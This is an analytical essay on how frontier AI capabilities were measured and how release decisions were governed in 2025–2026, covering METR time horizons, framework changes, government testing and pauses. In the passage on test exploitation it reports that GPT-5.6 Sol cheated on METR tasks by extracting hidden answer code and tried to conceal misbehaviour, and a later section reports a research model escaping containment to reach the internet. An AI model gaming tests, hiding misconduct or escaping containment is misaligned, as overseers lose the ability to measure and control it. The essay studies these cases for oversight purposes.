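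In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that no capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are built around capability thresholds.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat misuse differently, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. To counter misuse, they rely on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They also argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so restricting releases would not contain dangerous abilities for long.

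The releases of 2024 and 2025 fit this view quite well. OpenAI described o1-preview as a possible early sign of greater biological risk ten months before it treated any model as High. Anthropic saw warning signs in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had ASL-3 protections ready three months later. OpenAI tried out its safeguards on o3 before its rules required them for ChatGPT Agent. In laboratory tests, mid-2025 models helped novices much less than most forecasters had expected.

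### The case that institutions could not keep up

The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026, accepts their account of jobs and growth but not of danger. He argues that AI develops risks even its developers don't anticipate, and that this could justify government limits on what companies release. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

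These releases also support Thompson's argument. According to Epoch AI, o3 alone raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The results of the laboratory trial with novices came out almost nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Results that late cannot inform the decision to release a model, however useful they are afterward. Both companies had safeguards ready because they had chosen to prepare, which a less careful company might not have done.

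People who say that AI capabilities rose faster than the tests can mean that progress was sudden, unforeseen, or unmeasured. Each claim needs its own evidence, because forecasters can predict a sudden jump and testers can fail to measure steady progress.

### How much better was o3 at hacking than o1?

The most striking jump between the two models was in hacking. OpenAI tested them on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved when it had 12 attempts:

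| Level of challenge | o1-preview | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% | 80% | 89% |
| College | 25% | 13% | 55% | 68% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% | 41% | 59% |

Little more than four months after o1, o3 scored 46 points higher on professional challenges, about 4.5 times o1's score. For several reasons, this does not necessarily mean that o3 was 4.5 times as capable.

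One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI tested a weak checkpoint of o1, which followed instructions less well than o1-preview and scored below it at every level. If o1-preview is the starting point, the gap shrinks by only three points at professional level, from 46 to 43, and by 12 points at college level, from 55 to 43. The o1 that OpenAI released may have been better than the preview, so the checkpoint could explain somewhat more, but probably not most of the gap.

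The scoring method may also have raised o3's result. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and used "the best set of rollouts" to calculate success in 12 attempts. If this means that OpenAI chose the best 12 of the 16 runs, a challenge that o3 solved only once would still count as solved. In that case, picking 12 runs at random would have given a score of at least about 49%, so choosing the best runs could have added at most about ten points. This and the three points for the checkpoint would still leave more than 30 of the 46 points unexplained.

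OpenAI credits the improvement to better use of tools and an ability to benefit from long runs, and its other results support this. In December, OpenAI had noted that o1 often had good ideas but carried them out badly, and sometimes failed to change strategy when the first one didn't work. When OpenAI gave the models part of the code they needed for a simulated attack on an online shop's network, o3 could complete the attack fairly reliably, whereas older models did not always read the code properly.

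Better tool use makes a model more useful to anyone who wants to hack something, since good ideas are of little use if the model can't carry them out. But this gain also suggests that o1 already had much of the necessary knowledge, and that better scaffolding might have drawn out more of its ability in December 2024. So the improvement was probably large, but less abrupt than the jump from 13% to 59% implies.

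The scores also don't show how often a single attempt works. o3's success rate per attempt would be about 7% if every professional challenge was equally hard for it, but 59% if it solved the same 59% of challenges every time and never solved the others. The difference would matter to an attacker who risks detection with each failure, though it may not matter to one who can try repeatedly.

Hacking ability improved suddenly between o1 and o3, but not everything improved at this pace. Without help, o3 failed both of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, including a simple one with only two computers. On PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18%, compared with 23% for o1.

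### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon allows a comparison over a longer period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and hacking. The easiest, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person about a second. Others, such as speeding up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30, take hours.

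The method has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks with suitable tools, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the chance is 50%.

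A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, so it can't reliably do tasks that long. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about one-fifth as long as their horizon. For o3, with a horizon of about 92 minutes, that means tasks of about 18 minutes. If its success rate keeps falling at the same pace on longer tasks, o3 would succeed about 20% of the time on tasks five times as long as its horizon, or nearly eight hours.

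In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this continued, AI would reach a horizon of a month of human work between late 2028 and early 2031.

### Did the trend speed up?

If the horizon doubles every seven months from o3's 92 minutes, it should be 92 × 2^(m/7) minutes after m months. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a January note by METR (2026) on the method's limits.

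| Model | Months after o3 | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 h 10 min | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4 h | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 6 h | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |

GPT-5 was almost exactly on the old trend, but the later models were above it. The horizon doubled about every three and a quarter months from o3 to Opus 4.6, but about every five months from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimated doubling time depends a good deal on which model is last in the comparison. METR also changed its set of tasks during this period, which makes the comparison rougher.

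Other estimates also show faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He thought progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. That seems true of the whole period.

#### Problems with the scale

A tenfold increase in METR's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it can't explain the growth after o3, whose horizon was already above 30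 minutes.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

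The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. Most involved hacking or machine learning, skills that AI companies deliberately train their models to have. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon, and the gain might not carry over to other work.

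Some evidence suggests that performance on METR's tests doesn't fully carry over to ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from general capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on less structured tasks, although scores on those tasks were improving at a similar rate. METR's estimates are therefore a better guide to the direction and speed of progress than to what a model can do in an ordinary office.

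### Did anyone see it coming?

AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

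| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

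Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when progress is exponential. At a rate of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4%, a score of 10% would rise to 20%, not 12%.

Even people who worked closely with the data underestimated how fast capabilities would rise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra already considered her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

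Some forecasts were accurate, and at least one predicted progress that was too fast. In a survey that Epoch AI checked, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters did worst on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

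Todd's review also starts too late, in March 2025, to settle whether o1 was a surprise. His results show that people kept underestimating reasoning models after seeing what the first ones could do, which is perhaps harder to excuse than failing to foresee them.

Forecasters made the opposite error about practical effects, expecting the laboratory novices to get far more help from AI than they did. Todd notes that most people, himself included, had correctly expected little change in employment and economic growth. Kapoor and Narayanan's theory would predict this pattern of underestimated scores and slower practical effects. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns of a big gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful.

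For release decisions, though, the companies mainly needed to foresee danger in biology, and OpenAI and Anthropic both warned months in advance that a coming model might reach their thresholds for it. Most public forecasts did not foresee the progress, but this was much less true of the companies' own biological ratings.

### How the tests wore out

When OpenAI released o3, it thought one of its biological tests was close to saturation. Its coding interview questions were already too easy, and o3 got nearly all of them right. OpenAI cautioned that an interview question takes about an hour, whereas real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. The questions had therefore stopped being a useful test long before models could do the job they were meant to represent.

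OpenAI reported the hacking and PaperBench results only from runs without web browsing, because solutions to the challenges and information about the papers were online. This reduces contamination of the scores but makes them less realistic.

When tests become too easy for models, testers can replace them with longer ones, but these require many hours of human work. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Timing people on that set had taken 2,529 hours. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 6,000 hours. According to Cotra, METR has fewer long tasks and more often has to guess how long they take people, so its estimates for the newest models are much less precise.

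In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a useful correction to the headline trend, but they depend on human graders, who are slower than a computer and may disagree.

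Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect gradual change, agree with METR that existing tests are running out. In a post with several colleagues, they argue that benchmarks are effectively impossible for very long tasks, partly because of cost, and propose studying agents on real projects instead. Their example is Google's claim in May 2026 that AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google didn't release the code or the logs. A single project can show that something is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often an agent would succeed or how much help it had.

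### When the model exploits the test

Tests could still roughly measure progress among the models of 2025. The 95% range around METR's time horizons was usually about a factor of two in each direction, narrow enough to show that o3 was well ahead of GPT-4.5. By June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could no longer get a usable estimate.

The main obstacle was cheating. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

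- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule (95% range: 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. As with o3, counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability. Discarding the cheats leaves METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for tasks it didn't do, although finding a flaw in a test can take considerable skill.

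GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about METR's test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR warned that if a future model appeared much better behaved, it might have learned to avoid detection. Testers cannot determine before release whether this has happened unless they have deep access to the company's internal systems.

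METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

This was a sensible judgment with the evidence available, but the trend is only a good substitute for a measurement if progress is steady. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been a sudden leap, METR would have underestimated it by relying on the trend and could not have corrected the mistake with its own test.

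## Who had the power to delay a release

When tests could not settle whether o1, o3, Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent was dangerous, the company that wanted to sell the model decided how to interpret the results. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and could rewrite the rules. Outsiders could only advise: Apollo recommended against deploying an early version of Opus 4 but had no say in whether Anthropic released the repaired model.

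### The rules OpenAI changed a day before releasing o3

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3 the next day. Either version allowed OpenAI to release a model rated below High, so the change did not make o3 easier to release. It mattered more for ChatGPT Agent three months later. Under the old rules, as OpenAI explained with o1, it could deploy only models that scored Medium or lower with their safeguards in place. The new rules allow it to release a High model if it decides the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

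OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, calling that practice flawed. The criticism is fair, since o1's Low rating for nuclear risk had depended on refusals that an attacker might get past. But the old rule at least required a particular rating, while nobody outside OpenAI can say in advance what counts as "sufficiently" under the new one.

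The categories changed too:

| Category in 2023 | Treatment since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | OpenAI still tracks biology and chemistry; nuclear and radiological weapons are research categories |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI still tracks it |
| Model autonomy | OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy and self-replication are research categories |
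| Persuasion | Removed |

OpenAI studies the dangers in its research categories but has set no High or Critical threshold for them. To get a threshold, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons into the research categories partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. Even a very large danger can therefore lose its threshold because OpenAI cannot measure it.

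If a model is rated High in any of the three tracked categories, OpenAI must strengthen its security against theft. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before the model is released outside the company. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what protection would be adequate.

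#### The argument over persuasion

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the problem by banning political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. A safety researcher at another organisation thought this reasonable and told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that persuasion is harder to test before release and a much vaguer danger than weapons. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

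In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for ordinary propaganda. But OpenAI had formerly defined Critical as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and he argued that a model that persuasive could surely cause severe harm.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their models approached them. Her concern had some basis, since persuasion was one of the two categories behind o1's overall Medium rating. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad it had updated the framework at all.

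### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

The new framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a response to shifts in the field.

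The reasoning is that an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm and still inconvenience honest users.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause would encourage a race to the bottom, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race was already speeding up. OpenAI wrote the last condition to prevent such a race, but it only partly does so. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 85% and still be more protective. If a third company then released a model at 60%, OpenAI could lower its rate again. The clause ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful competitor and sets no absolute floor. OpenAI also judges for itself whether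 it has met all the conditions.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy covered training as well as release. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its safety procedures.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In 2023 it had hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this had not happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing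 ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

This argument is serious because Anthropic's rivals would probably continue if it stopped for a year, and the most capable models would then come from companies that Anthropic considers less careful. But any leading company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses, however dangerous the models become. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it had become hard to keep, but that is mainly when such a promise is useful.

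In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

In place of the pause, Anthropic added recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for its own safety work, and regular risk reports that allow for outside review. METR's critical review of October 2026 examined one of these reports. Outsiders now learn more than they learned about Opus 4, but they have less assurance about what Anthropic will do if the findings are bad.

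The rules also kept changing. Anthropic lists further versions that took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, making four in about three months. Many such revisions may be minor, but an outsider has to compare the documents line by line to find out.

### What the government institutes could do

The American and British AI Safety Institutes tested o1 before its release because OpenAI let them. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

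The institutes tested o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, with help from specialists at the National Security Agency and other American agencies. The table compares some of o1's results outside biology with the best score among four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | American | 45% | 35% |
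| Hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level | British | 79% | 90% |
| Improving machine-learning models | American | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | British | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | British | 57% | 58% |

o1 was therefore roughly level with models already on the market, apart from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The results weren't very precise. For a harder set of British hacking challenges, the summary by NIST gives o1 a score of 36%, while the full report gives 46%. The institutes also had limited time and spent much less on the model than a human expert would cost.

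US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading their results as an indication that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They published their findings on 18 December, almost two weeks after o1's release.

For o3, OpenAI gave the American institute access to test hacking and biology. The British institute could also test chemistry, the model's ability to act on its own and an early version of the safeguards. Neither institute could demand more time, require OpenAI to publish the findings or delay the release. The British institute's most useful contribution was finding seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, which helped because OpenAI chose to fix the weaknesses they exposed.

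Voluntary access also depends on politics. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost much of its original purpose in 2025, when the Trump administration wanted it to promote faster AI development. But in May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

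### The time Washington stopped a model

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could halt access to a model without a new law. On Friday 12 June, it issued an export-control directive telling Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public that week, and the stronger Mythos 5, which was available to a limited group. Anthropic took both models offline (AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)).

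Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concerns. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

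Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. But in late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved users individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

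CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the scheme in August but had not published it in September. The test for deciding which models to cover is secret but depends on their hacking ability, and the first round excludes open-weight models. The scheme might not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology, the main concern with o3, Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent.

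A government that can act this quickly is a real check on a company. But if outsiders don't know what the officials tested or why they were satisfied 18 days later, the public can judge the government's decision little better than it could judge the companies' own. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint and asked for clear rules instead of changing directives.

### What the law requires in December 2026

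The laws that now apply to the most advanced models were not yet in effect when OpenAI and Anthropic released these four. The European Union's requirements took effect on 2 August 2025, about two weeks after ChatGPT Agent came out, and California's on 1 January 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that both laws borrow from the companies' own frameworks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney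 general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a company in California now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety rules. But it still writes those rules, and it can weaken them if it explains why. The state cannot use SB 53 to block a release. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which the company announced and explained.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models that were already on sale when the duties began, including the four discussed here, have until August 2027 to comply.

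OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on it. Each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, though regulators can challenge its reasoning. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but it can withdraw them, and that power is the clearest legal check on a release decision in either jurisdiction.

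**The United States as a whole.** No federal law requires a company to test a frontier model or get approval to release it. Congress has several proposals:

- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).
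- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan House bill that could become the first comprehensive federal law on frontier models, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would oblige developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the main dispute was over who would run the tests.
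- In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

Of these, the Senate proposal would change the most, because it would give someone outside the company a clear legal power to block a release. It would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave Americans with less protection than California now provides.

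### Should companies make these decisions?

Companies can act much faster than legislators. Anthropic saw warning signs in Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and had ASL-3 protections running by May, while Congress has spent longer than that discussing draft legislation. A law with fixed tests could also go out of date quickly, as several of the written biology tests did within a year.

Companies also know more about their models than outside evaluators do, because they have every checkpoint, versions without refusal training, and staff who know how the model learned to use its tools. METR lacked some of this when it evaluated o1, and the government institutes had trouble with the same model. An agency with legal power but no better access would therefore often have to guess.

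Perhaps the best argument for voluntary rules is that a company can take precautions before it has proof. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI to ChatGPT Agent, without definitive evidence that either model was dangerous. A government that had to defend an order for those safeguards in court might have lost both cases. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the company to show that its model falls short of a threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, so that uncertainty would be a reason for safeguards.

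The case against voluntary rules is that they are weakest when they matter most, because caution is much harder for a company when it would delay a release by months than when safeguards are ready, as OpenAI's were for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened important rules as competition grew, and both cited it as a reason. Voluntary rules also don't restrain a company that doesn't want any, as xAI showed when it released Grok 4 without safety information. Bogen concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far", which seems right. Companies' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in testing, but not to give them the final decision on a release.

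### The pauses of 2026

Companies did delay some work in 2026, although no law made them do it:

| Start or announcement | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US government | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
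| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came only after containment had failed and a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, both useful repairs.

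Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters were better. The pause came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause, and the company chose the length and could shorten it.

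The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The postponement is probably so much shorter than the delay in large part because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped.

The delay still has some use despite this estimate, because it gives Anthropic's staff six weeks to strengthen the company's security before they train a more capable model. But the estimate supports what Anthropic said in February about the limits of acting alone. If governments want more than a few days to prepare for dangerous capabilities, they will probably need a delay that binds all the leading developers.
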